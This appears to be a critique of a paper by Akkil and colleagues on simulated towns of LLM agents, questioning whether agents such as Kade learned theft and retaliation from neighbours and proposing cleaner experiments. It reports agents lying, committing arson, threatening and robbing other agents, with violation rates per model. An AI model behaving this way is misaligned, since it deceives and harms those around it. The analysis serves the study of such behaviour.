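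Even if the difference is real, Kade may not have learned anything from its neighbours. Nobody committed arson in the Claude town, so Kade never had to decide there how to respond to someone who had burned down its home. It may already have had the same tendency to retaliate. Akkil and colleagues also found no confirmed lies by the two Claude agents in the mixed town, although the ten in the Claude town had told more lies than the agents of any other town. That would be odd if agents picked up bad habits from their neighbours.

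Akkil and colleagues think the surrounding population affected Grok too. Grok agents committed violations in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one, a difference Akkil and colleagues attribute to a "low-violation majority" around them. Elsewhere, they say the Claude agents in the mixed town lived among a "high-violation majority". The first description is more accurate, since two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's table.

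Grok's roles may also explain its improvement. In the Grok town, Grok played all ten roles. In the mixed town it played only the scientist, the capability architect and the intel specialist, while Gemini played the conflict mediator and the resource strategist, two of the three roles involved in the Grok town's first fights. A fairer comparison would look at Grok in the same three roles in both towns. Akkil and colleagues say they are releasing the logs, so other researchers could make this comparison.

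The paper argues that crime depends more on the model than on the role, because Kade's crime rate was 0.07% when it ran on Claude in the mixed town and 3.6% when it ran on Grok in the Grok town. The gap is large, but the two Kades also had different neighbours. Within the mixed town, neither the model nor the wording of the role fully predicts violations. Flora committed them in 7.8% of its actions and Anchor, also on Gemini, in 0.6%, even though Anchor's role, unlike Flora's, called for physical confrontations. Running the mixed town several times with the models assigned to different roles each time would help to separate the effect of the model from that of the role.

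A simpler experiment could test whether Kade learned to steal or was just provoked. The platform can stage shocks such as a rogue agent, so an experimenter could add an arsonist to several Claude towns on the first day and see how the agents respond to losing their homes. If they threaten and rob the arsonist straight away, retaliation is part of how Claude behaves in this environment, and the peaceful town had never provoked it. If they retaliate only after days among violent neighbours, with the same number of fires, the idea that they learned it from others becomes much more convincing.
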